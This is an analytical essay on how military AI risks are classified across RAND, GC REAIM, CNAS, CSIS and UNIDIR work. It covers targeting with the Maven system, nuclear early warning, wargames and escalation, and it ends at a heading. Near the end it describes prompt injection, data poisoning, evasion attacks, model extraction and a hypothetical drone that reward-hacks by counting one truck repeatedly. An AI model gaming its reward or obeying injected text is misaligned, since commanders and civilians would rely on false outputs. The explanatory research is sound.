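The Air Force wanted to know whether American ethical restraint might put the United States at a disadvantage, and whether any of the three powers had ethical limits that an opponent could exploit. The study found no specific weakness of that kind. It advised the United States to stay at the forefront of military AI, with precautions, because holding back would let its rivals take the lead. If China and Russia followed the same advice, they would create the kind of race that the study warns against.

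An example from the study shows how the class of a risk can depend on which side assesses it. In 1991, the US defence research agency DARPA partly tested the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, software for planning nuclear war. DARPA wanted it to rewrite the American nuclear war plan in three days instead of 18 months, and to cut the time for retargeting strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes. For an American planner this was an operational gain, since the United States could have adjusted its response while under attack. A Soviet planner could have seen the faster planning as a threat to the Soviet second strike and a reason to launch sooner, which would have made it a strategic risk for both countries. The Soviet Union collapsed and the project ended before anyone learned how Soviet planners would respond.

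In March 2024, Britain's defence and foreign ministries commissioned a short scoping study of the strategic level alone, RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, because most earlier research had dealt with tactics or with civilian AI. According to GovConExec, a trade publication, the study advised governments to deal first with the manipulation of information, the growing power of non-state actors, and the safety and security of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. A chapter listed by RAND, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, adds the balance between attack and defence, and competition for talent, data and computing power. Both works widen the strategic class well beyond crises between armies, which helps with national planning but makes it harder to name one remedy for the whole class.

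### Sorting by setting

*Responsible by Design* (2025) instead sorts risks by the setting in which armed forces use AI, and each setting has its own main body of law. The report is by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first REAIM summit in 2023.

| Setting | Main body of law | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|
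| Peace and security | UN Charter rules on when a state may use force | escalation, proliferation, dependence on foreign states or private companies |
| Conduct of armed conflict | humanitarian law | misidentified civilians, overreliance on software, loss of human judgment |
| Beyond armed conflict | human rights law, environmental treaties | intrusive surveillance, unlawful force by police, pollution |

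A face-recognition system can move between these settings without any change to its code. Soldiers may use it to look for enemy fighters at a wartime checkpoint, and border police may use it on travellers a year later. The software could make the same mistakes in both places, but the rules on lethal force are much stricter for the police. A scheme based on technical faults would not capture that difference. The settings still overlap legally, because human rights law continues to apply during war.

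Within armed conflict, the commission divides the risks again by whether they affect the warring parties, their commanders and troops, or civilians. It says the danger to civilians may be the most acute. It gives particular attention to decision-support systems, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. A program that recommends a strike leaves less of the reasoning to the officer than one that only labels vehicles in a photograph, even though the officer formally decides in both cases.

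The commission also describes how such software can distort judgment. Someone who sees a first estimate of two civilian casualties may give too little weight to later evidence that the building is full, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Over time, commanders who always rely on a program for these estimates may lose the ability to make them unaided, and with it the ability to notice a bad one.

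The evidence on whether AI helps or harms civilians overall is weak. GC REAIM finds little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It also reports repeated failures to comply with humanitarian law in practice, but for this it cites a chapter on accountability and a worldwide review of AI policy. A comparison of similar strikes with and without AI would be much stronger evidence, but armies have little reason to publish one.

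### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The US military used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran from February to April 2026. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter against building "warfare technology", and Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the system's predecessor.

Maven's role in helping to identify targets is documented. That doesn't establish that the software chose them, that officers approved its suggestions without checking, or that an error in it killed particular civilians. Each of these allegations needs its own evidence. To connect a civilian death to Maven, investigators would need to know what the system displayed about the site, how old the data was, what other intelligence the officers had and how long they spent on it. If an old database wrongly listed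 a building as a barracks, the same deaths could result whether a person or a program looked it up.

The first legal question is whether the United States and Israel were entitled to attack Iran at all. The UN Charter governs this, and the answer doesn't depend on what software they used. Humanitarian law then applies to each strike separately, so a strike can obey or break the rules on targets whether or not the war is lawful. For a strike that used Maven, the central question is whether the officers took feasible precautions. Accepting a recommendation from the software would not excuse them from that duty. States remain responsible for what their forces do with software, but convicting an individual of a war crime requires proof of that person's state of mind, which is hard to establish if an officer sincerely trusted the recommendation.

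The operational concerns are error and tempo, and they interact. In a hypothetical example, ten analysts each have ten hours a day to check targets proposed by software. If the software proposes 100 targets a day, they have an hour for each, but if it proposes 1,000, they have six minutes. Even if the faster software is more accurate, with 2 per cent of its proposals wrong instead of 5 per cent, the number of wrong proposals rises from five a day to 20, and the analysts have a tenth of the time to catch each one. An army could therefore truthfully report better accuracy while civilians faced more danger.

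At the strategic level, the decision to attack Iran was deliberate escalation by political leaders, and software is not needed to explain it. Maven is more relevant to how a war might widen. A program that ranks sites by military value may rank highly a site, such as a leader's residence or a main oil terminal, whose loss the enemy would treat as a change in the kind of war it is fighting. An officer could approve that strike without expecting such a reaction, which would be inadvertent escalation. Other governments may also conclude from the campaign that they need to select targets as quickly as the United States does. That could leave less time to reconsider in a future crisis, including one that involves neither Iran nor Israel.

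### What each level recommends

Lawyers would start by reviewing the system before anyone uses it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States is not a party but has a long-standing policy of reviewing its weapons. A missile clearly needs such a review, but a program that only recommends targets is easier to treat as office software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has a similar gap. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it was written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Maven does not fire weapons. Rules on human judgment for decision-support systems would have to cover the time and information an officer needs before approving a strike.

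The operational remedies are testing and training. Tests should include outdated data, deliberate deception and the workload of a real campaign, since a check that works when officers have an hour per target may fail when they have six minutes. Training should teach officers when to distrust the system as well as how to operate it. GC REAIM also wants armed forces to record design decisions, test results and uses throughout a system's life, which would help investigators distinguish a software error from a human one.

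Rivals need dialogue to reduce strategic risks. During a war, a hotline can help one side explain that it hit the wrong site, though it could not have prevented a deliberate attack on Iran. Rivals can do more in peacetime, for example by discussing which attacks they would regard as a major escalation. The commission also asks states to agree "at a legally binding level" that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it allows them to pursue this through national policy declarations, which a later government could usually withdraw.

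A scheme that puts law and strategy in separate classes makes it easy for states to discuss one and avoid the other. In UN talks, for example, Russia has accepted the need for human control over weapons while insisting that each state should decide what form that control takes and that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. A government can repeat that position for years without discussing how its systems might behave in a crisis. Two nuclear powers can hold serious talks on escalation and never mention civilians. The pace of targeting could go unaddressed in both forums, because lawyers would examine individual strikes and strategists would consider the war as a whole.

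The best argument for separate classes is that they allow partial agreement, since rivals who had to settle everything at once might settle nothing. Morgan and colleagues doubt that China's stated concern for human dignity is sincere, but they believe that China and Russia really do fear unreliable weapons and uncontrolled escalation. A measure from one class can also serve another. For example, the study proposes shared standards for legal reviews and for testing as confidence-building measures.

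This is a good reason to keep the negotiations separate, but not the analysis. Before a government discusses a system like Maven in any forum, its lawyers, engineers and diplomats could all examine the same practical limit, such as how many targets a team may approve in a day.

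## Sorting by path to war in Horowitz and Scharre's report

A daily limit on targets would give officers time to check each one, but an army that kept to it would fight more slowly than an enemy that didn't. Speed is one of several paths from military AI to war in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. They sort risks by how each could lead to a war that neither side wanted, and they use three families:

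- General effects on warfare can occur even if every system works as its designers intended. Combat may become too fast for people to control, for example, or leaders may take more risks because machines do the fighting.
- The limits of machine learning can cause a conflict that nobody intended. Software may fail in a situation its training data didn't cover, or carry out instructions that a soldier would have seen no longer made sense.
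- Particular missions are dangerous because so much is at stake. Nuclear operations are the main example.

The families overlap because one is defined by a cause, the limits of machine learning, and another by a setting, nuclear missions. Software that mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack belongs to both. The division still helps in choosing a remedy, and Horowitz and Scharre propose different confidence-building measures for each family. Better testing can make software fail less often, but it can't slow combat that is too fast because the software works well. Some nuclear tasks may be too dangerous to automate no matter how good the tests are.

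Horowitz and Scharre don't believe states are in an AI arms race. Military spending on AI was modest when they wrote, and they compared the adoption of AI to that of computers. Most of the paths to war they describe would exist without a race, although a race would tempt armies to cut testing short.

### Less time to decide

Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". The pressure to match an enemy's speed, which Bob Work described, could push armies to that point even if they don't want to reach it. Every war includes friendly fire, civilian deaths and poor decisions by junior officers. Leaders can often contain the consequences, but not if machines on both sides have responded several times before anyone reports the first mistake.

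Fast, autonomous forces can also be hard to stop. A drone that continues its mission without a radio link can't receive an order to cease fire. Human forces had the same problem in January 1815, when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of a peace treaty had not yet reached them.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird argues that speed could start a war as well as prolong one. A state that fears a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may strike first, because it expects to be too weak to respond afterwards. Commanders value acting faster than an enemy can decide, and Laird accepts that this has advantages against a state like Iraq or Serbia. Against a nuclear power, it could leave the enemy's leaders too little time to consider a way out.

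AI can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to confirm the launch, a leader has 20 minutes to respond. Software that confirms the launch in 2 minutes would give the leader 28. The effect of AI on decision time therefore depends on whether it speeds up the attack, the analysis, or both.

### Reactions that nobody planned

Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system to work well in familiar conditions and fail abruptly outside them. Horowitz and Scharre think it is especially dangerous in disputed areas, where rival forces meet often and their governments want to avoid a war. A human patrol can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021, even the most advanced AI systems could not understand guidance this broad. Today's language models can interpret such an order, but a commander still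 can't be sure how they would apply it in an untested situation.

Two systems can also cause trouble together even when neither has failed. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. One program set its price slightly below its rival's and the other set its price about 27 per cent above, so both prices rose by more than a quarter each round.

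Uncrewed boats could behave similarly in disputed waters. One navy might program its boat to follow any foreign vessel closely, while another programs its boat to switch on its targeting radar when a vessel comes too near. If the first boat is also programmed to jam any targeting radar, a routine patrol would become an electronic attack. Each navy could test its own boat thoroughly and miss the problem, because it appears only when the two boats meet.

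Drones already cause incidents in such places. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in 2019. In both cases people decided what to do next, and more autonomy would give them fewer chances to do so.

### An order or a malfunction

When an autonomous system fires on a country's soldiers, that country's leaders need to know whether anyone ordered the attack. The other government may have chosen to escalate, the software may have followed a rule its commander had forgotten, or the system may have malfunctioned. In this report's terms, these would be deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation respectively, but they could look the same to the country attacked.

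Governments have always had some doubt about whether a rival's troops were acting on orders. Software makes the problem worse because it is harder to verify a government's claim that an action was unintended. A government can put a disobedient officer on trial, but to prove a software fault it might have to reveal how its weapons work. Even then, the other side might suspect that engineers had added the fault to the code afterwards.

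Machines may also misread human signals. Laird describes a commander who reduces attacks to show restraint and make room for talks. An autonomous force programmed to exploit every opening could treat the lull as a chance to advance. It could mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives a reason for less concern. Past data contains many military movements and very few wars, so software trained on it should usually not treat an unusual movement as the start of a war. This is a good argument about warning software that estimates probabilities, but it is less reassuring about a weapon trained to win engagements, which might exploit a pause without assessing the enemy's intentions.

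### Strength that rivals can't measure

As military power comes to depend more on software, which outsiders can't count the way they count tanks, two governments may each believe they would win a war against the other. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that AI could also help prevent some wars, if it makes intelligence analysis much better and governments understand each other's strength more clearly as a result.

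CSIS tested this path with a wargame in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They acted for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same information, except that it told only one group how extensively Purple State used AI. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The organisers had secretly decided in advance that Purple State would escalate in every round.

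The two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly. Players in both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. Those who didn't know about Purple State's AI were more eager to talk to Purple State, partly to learn about its AI. CSIS concludes that intelligence gaps about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only after fighting has begun. Each side may then attack the other's sensors and communications, and could trigger an automatic response it didn't know existed.

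This is useful evidence against the idea that uncertainty about AI makes every crisis more dangerous. But each group had only about 15 players, so the experiment would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 per cent of one group choosing an option and 80 per cent of the other. The experiment doesn't support CSIS's broader statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The players were also people with time to talk, so the game couldn't test what happens when software responds first.

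### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed forces make it easier for leaders to take risks. A leader may send a drone where sending a pilot would seem reckless, which creates more opportunities for a clash. However, a government may have less reason to retaliate if it loses a drone than if it loses a pilot.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how military planners respond to such a loss. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost an MC-12 Liberty aircraft and its crew of four.

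None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Most of the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

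Seven games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. But if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, all three would end up in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 times.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

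Two incidents in 2015 fit this pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This comparison is less controlled than the wargame's, because the jet was the second loss in two months and Russia may have been less patient by then.

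The results come from American military personnel, but civilian leaders decide whether to go to war. The results also concern remotely piloted drones, and the crisis might have developed very differently if an autonomous drone had fired before the enemy shot it down. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot down an aircraft if they know it has no crew. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes a moral hazard in which lower costs encourage leaders to use force more often.

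The overall effect depends on both the number of incidents and the response to each. In an invented example, crewed flights lead to two shootdowns in ten years, each with a 30 per cent chance of serious retaliation, so a government could expect 0.6 cases of serious retaliation. Drones that reduced the chance to 3 per cent would produce the same number if they led to 20 shootdowns over the same period. The risk of war could therefore stay the same even if governments showed more restraint after each loss.

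### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems could affect deterrence and escalation in a conventional conflict. The game was set in a future East Asia, where China, the United States and American allies had deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation retells the main moves:

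1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
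4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

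RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The account of the moves gives clearer evidence for two other paths to war. The American players couldn't interpret a decision by China's AI, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to signal resolve. Such a signal shows commitment partly because the players give up some control, which also makes an accident more likely.

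The game is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's findings. He expected restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continued, and the American and Japanese players retaliated only after losing several uncrewed systems. Their retaliation changed the conflict because it killed people. But this was a single game with a complicated story, and other players might have stopped much earlier, so it is better evidence that this path is possible than that it is likely.

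RAND also compared combinations of people and machines. It considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are most exposed to attack. The opposite combination, with machines deciding and people exposed, was the most dangerous. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but China kept the initiative and largely determined when the conflict escalated. A state that adopts the safer arrangement alone may therefore put itself at a military disadvantage.

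### Early warning and the Petrov case

Mistakes matter most in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the best-known mistake involved no AI. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring satellite data for signs of an American missile attack. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles the system had reported.

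Horowitz, writing alone in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, believes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. We can't be sure, because Petrov didn't control any missiles and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and an officer would have endorsed the warning.

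AI might recognise a launch faster or more accurately than the Soviet system did. But there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so developers would have to use simulations, and software can fail when a real event differs from the simulated ones. An enemy or a third party might also deceive or hack it. If officers came to trust the software completely, a government might employ fewer of them, or an officer in Petrov's position might accept a false warning.

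The right amount of trust depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how reliable the system is. For a system that never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is roughly:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(attack) ÷ [P(attack) + P(false alarm)]

The table uses invented figures for a single day.

| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
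|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

On a quiet day, an alarm from the better system would still be false about 10 times out of 11, but an officer who had worked with it for years without a false alarm might find that hard to believe. In a severe crisis, if the estimate of one in 1,000 were correct, the same alarm would probably be genuine. But the people making that estimate would be frightened and short of information, so a misperception about the enemy could make a false alarm look convincing.

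Experiments on automation bias give some reason for concern. Horowitz cites work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People who had the aid did worse than those who didn't, because they missed events that it failed to report and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Training may help nuclear officers avoid these errors, but they will rarely if ever have experienced the event they are watching for.

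States can also automate retaliation, as well as warning. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand", although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. By most accounts, it would contact the general staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the order to fire.

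Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that such a system has a strategic logic. Leaders who are certain their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch in response to an uncertain warning. In Petrov's situation, that could have given leaders more time. But a fault in the automated system could itself start a war. Banning it would remove that danger but could make a state that fears for its leaders more willing to strike first.

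### Fear for second-strike forces

AI could increase nuclear risk without being part of any nuclear system, as the example of the 20 mobile launchers showed. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND thought faster intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable.

Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined their images with other intelligence. Sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could also detect submarines on their way to the Atlantic.

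He doubts that either would be enough for a successful first strike. An attacker has to find all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads would narrow the search, and an armed drone already overhead would shorten the delay, but the attacker would have to succeed against nearly every launcher. Submarines are even harder targets, because underwater drones have limited power and radio signals travel poorly through seawater.

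Conventional attacks could cause similar fears. Laird imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030, in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous drones against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO wants only to expel an invasion force. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. This would be inadvertent escalation, much like the danger Barry Posen described in the 1980s, and more accurate drones would not prevent it.

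Some states might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles to protect the weapons. Russia has announced an underwater drone called Poseidon that would carry a large nuclear weapon, although there is disagreement about how close it is to deployment. An uncrewed submarine could stay at sea for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air could fly for weeks. These longer patrols could make a state feel more secure, but nobody would be on board to notice a fault or question an order in a crisis.

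### Confidence in second-strike forces

Horowitz's 2026 article responds to a growing literature on these dangers, in which he includes 2025 studies by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and CNAS. On the more worried view, several pressures reinforce each other. Fast conventional war makes leaders afraid of losing their weapons, so they prepare to launch on warning or let local commanders order a launch. They then depend more on software and have less time to question it.

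Horowitz objects that many of these arguments assume governments will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to control nuclear escalation themselves, so a government would need a strong reason to hand that control to software it didn't fully trust. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control nuclear weapons.

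Horowitz thinks a state might adopt risky automation because it fears for its second-strike forces. A state confident that it can retaliate after an attack has little to gain from such automation, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept a higher chance of an accident in return for a more certain response. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. Two states could therefore face very different risks from the same software.

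His argument about psychology is that people can misjudge how good a technology is. Early enthusiasm can lead them to trust it too much, and he expects AI to be most dangerous at this stage. After some failures, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although faster-firing ones were ready. In early warning, people with too little trust could reject software that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should come closer to the technology's actual performance.

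This pattern is plausible, but nuclear early warning provides few chances to gain experience. People learn how far to trust a navigation app because they see every day whether it is right. An early-warning officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real missile attack, and the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. Horowitz also notes that not all technologies go through these stages.

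Organisations matter because they decide who can question the software. Horowitz argues that authoritarian leaders may want more automation because they fear officers will disobey a launch order or turn against the regime. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a warning of a US missile attack. An authoritarian leader could see similar doubt as disloyalty. A democracy could also weaken this check, for example by putting fewer officers on duty to save money.

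AI can change the confidence on which Horowitz's argument depends. If a rival's sensors improve, a state that felt secure may begin to feel vulnerable and accept risks it used to reject. He recognises that faster progress in AI and related technologies would increase this danger, although it could also make warning software more reliable. To show how uncertain the pace is, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected to wait about 45 years, on average, for a program that could do mathematical research by itself. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Forecasts of slow progress are no longer very reassuring, although better software alone won't make submarines easy to find, because that also requires better batteries and sensors.

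Horowitz and the more worried writers reach different conclusions, but both expect overconfidence and fear to cause most of the danger. Horowitz also accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. They differ mainly on how far the desire for control will restrain governments. His account gives a better guide to which states need attention, but it also implies that those states will be the hardest to persuade to sign a promise not to build automatic launch systems, because states that doubt their ability to retaliate have the most reason to want them.

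## Sorting by source and effect in the UNIDIR taxonomy

A government's fear of losing its nuclear forces may explain why it automates a warning system, but not why the software then mistakes a reflection for a missile. Puscas classifies this kind of failure in one half of her scheme and its political effects in the other. She interviewed seven experts for her 2023 report, which she wrote for UNIDIR to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures. The UN Security Council had held its first debate on AI that July, but diplomats had no overall framework for the risks because specialists in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology had mostly studied those in their own fields.

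| Cluster | Class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the technology | Safety | unintended failures, such as brittleness and badly specified goals |
| | Cybersecurity | deliberate attacks on an AI system |
| | Human-machine interaction | automation bias and other mismatches between trust and performance |
| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | bad decisions based on AI forecasts or intelligence |
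| | Escalation | conflicts that widen or intensify, including nuclear crises and those that disinformation inflames |
| | Proliferation | the spread of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and AI itself |

### How a fault becomes a danger

The technology risks can appear in any system, whatever it is used for. An image classifier that fails in fog will do so whether it is counting lorries at a depot or picking targets. The global security risks depend on what armed forces do with AI and how other governments respond. Engineers can therefore work on the technology risks without knowing where a system will be deployed. Diplomats can work on the global security risks even if their governments don't share code.

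One of Puscas's scenarios connects the two. The air defences around a military base use AI to process sensor data and respond within eight seconds of detecting a threat. The software misclassifies an unusual glare on the horizon as a missile attack and launches interceptors. Another state's early-warning systems detect the interceptors, and that state orders a counter-attack.

The glare exposed a safety fault, the eight-second limit left people almost no time to catch it, and the other state escalated because of its false belief. Each step has a different remedy. More varied training data might prevent the misclassification, and a slower response would let an officer check the sky. The launching state could explain the launch over a hotline, provided the other state waited long enough to answer the call.

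Many faults never get that far. If software that schedules maintenance for fighter jets malfunctions, the air force may have fewer jets for a week. If the same software clears an unsafe jet to fly, the jet may fail during a bombing exercise and kill people.

Some dangers in the second cluster can arise without a fault. A state may feel threatened by a rival's investment in AI before the rival has deployed anything, and it may overestimate what the rival can do. Faults explain proliferation especially poorly, because software that works well is more attractive to copy than software that fails. The main exception is a security failure that lets someone steal a model.

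Puscas counts a risk only if it could cause accidents or escalation, make certain weapons hard for states to contain, or worsen relations between states. That suits talks on confidence-building measures but gives little weight to harm to civilians. Morgan and colleagues treated breaches of the law of armed conflict as a separate class of risk, whereas in Puscas's taxonomy an unlawful strike would matter mainly for the tension it caused.

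### Failures that nobody intends

Brittleness is among the most common safety concerns. Puscas gives the example of a program that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of photographs but misses one when the weather changes. Even a well-made program can fail this way, because some patterns that held in its training images don't hold in a storm.

Engineers call a difference between training data and real conditions distributional shift. Ordinary tests can miss it, as some invented figures show. Suppose the program recognises 99 per cent of ships in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, and 5 per cent of the test images contain fog:

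accuracy in testing = 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

If a navy then uses the program in a sea where half the images contain fog, accuracy falls to about 80 per cent, although nobody has changed the code. A buyer who saw separate results for clear weather and fog could have predicted the drop. But separate results help only with conditions the testers thought to include.

A system can also do exactly what its designers specified without achieving what they wanted. In reinforcement learning, developers add or deduct points for a program's actions, and the program learns the behaviour that earns the most. Developers have to express their goal as a score, which may leave out part of the goal. Reward hacking occurs when the program scores well in a way that defeats the purpose. Puscas imagines a target-recognition system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects in an area. It may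 learn to circle one small part of the area and detect the same truck repeatedly.

Suppose the area contains ten trucks and a full search takes an hour. A proper search earns ten points, but a drone that detects the same truck every minute for that hour earns 60. The error could mislead a commander, because a report of 60 trucks might look like preparation for an attack. Developers could reward only new trucks, but the program must then recognise trucks it has already seen. If it does this badly, it could still score well by viewing one truck from several angles.

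Neural networks extract patterns from data automatically, so developers do not have to describe every feature of a task. However, the networks may learn coincidental patterns. An uncrewed vehicle on watch duty, for example, might associate trees with warehouses because it often encountered them together. Developers find and fix many such failures during training, but Puscas thinks it is impractical to assume they always will.

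### Attacks on AI systems

Cybersecurity risks involve an attacker who wants the system to fail or reveal something. Puscas borrows the three headings that specialists use for attacks on other computer systems:

- Confidentiality attacks extract hidden information about a model or its training data.
- Integrity attacks corrupt what a model learns or what it perceives, so that it gives wrong answers.
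- Availability attacks slow a model down or stop it.

An attacker can steal secret information from a model without breaking into the computer that holds it. The attacker may be able to build a close copy by submitting many inputs and recording the outputs. Other methods reveal whether a particular item was in the training data, or reconstruct typical features of the things a model recognises. An enemy that obtained such information might learn which vehicles an army's software recognises and which it misses.

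Integrity attacks have received the most attention from policymakers. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the examples a model learns from. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from various angles. Others hid whole military aircraft from detection software by adding patches to aerial photographs. They didn't print the patches and test them on a real plane, so their result is weaker evidence of what would happen on a battlefield, where light and distance change.

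Language models have a related weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker uses carefully written text to steer a model past its safeguards. The attacker can also hide the instructions in a sound clip or an image, and an unsuspecting user who asks a chatbot about the image becomes the victim.

Availability attacks may use inputs that make a neural network take far more energy and time than usual. A delay of several seconds could be fatal in missile defence, though it would barely matter in a supply office.

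Attackers can compromise a drone in many ways. Developers often adapt models that large companies have already trained, so someone who tampers with a shared model or with public data may affect a drone without direct access to it. If a whole fleet runs the same code, a method that takes control of one drone may work on all of them.

An attack can succeed even if the operators notice it. In another of Puscas's scenarios, a rogue actor paints military insignia on civilian buses and puts misleading markings on military vehicles. The remote operators realise what has happened, hold their fire and turn off the recognition software. The buses are safe, but the operators have lost a tool they relied on and need more time to find the right target.

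Developers can defend models against attacks, but rarely permanently. In one study, researchers built several versions of an evasion attack in an afternoon, each with fewer than 20 lines of code. Developers can often repair ordinary software with a small patch, whereas a flaw in a model may require retraining. Training a model on examples of one attack makes it more robust against that attack, but can make it more vulnerable to others. Some protections for private data also reduce accuracy. Even so, defences make attacks harder, and many attacks require a lot of data or trial and error.

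### Too much trust and too little

People can misuse a system that works as its engineers intended. Their trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *AI Risks Taxonomy*, the short version of Puscas's report, describes both too little trust, which leads people to ignore good advice (algorithm aversion), and too much, which leads to automation bias.

No formula produces the right amount of trust. Trust varies with a person's temperament, the situation and their experience of the system. Operators tend to relax when a machine has worked well for a long time, and busy operators turn their attention to other tasks. Their skills also fade without practice. In 1983, the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described it as one of the "ironies of automation" that the operator's response to a failure matters more as the automation becomes more advanced.

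In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Airliners illustrate the role of design. Airbus builds in hard limits to prevent dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Both approaches have good safety records, but both manufacturers have had crashes in which crews did not understand what the automation was doing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently safer, but that a manufacturer should apply its choice consistently and tell pilots about any departure from it.

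### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

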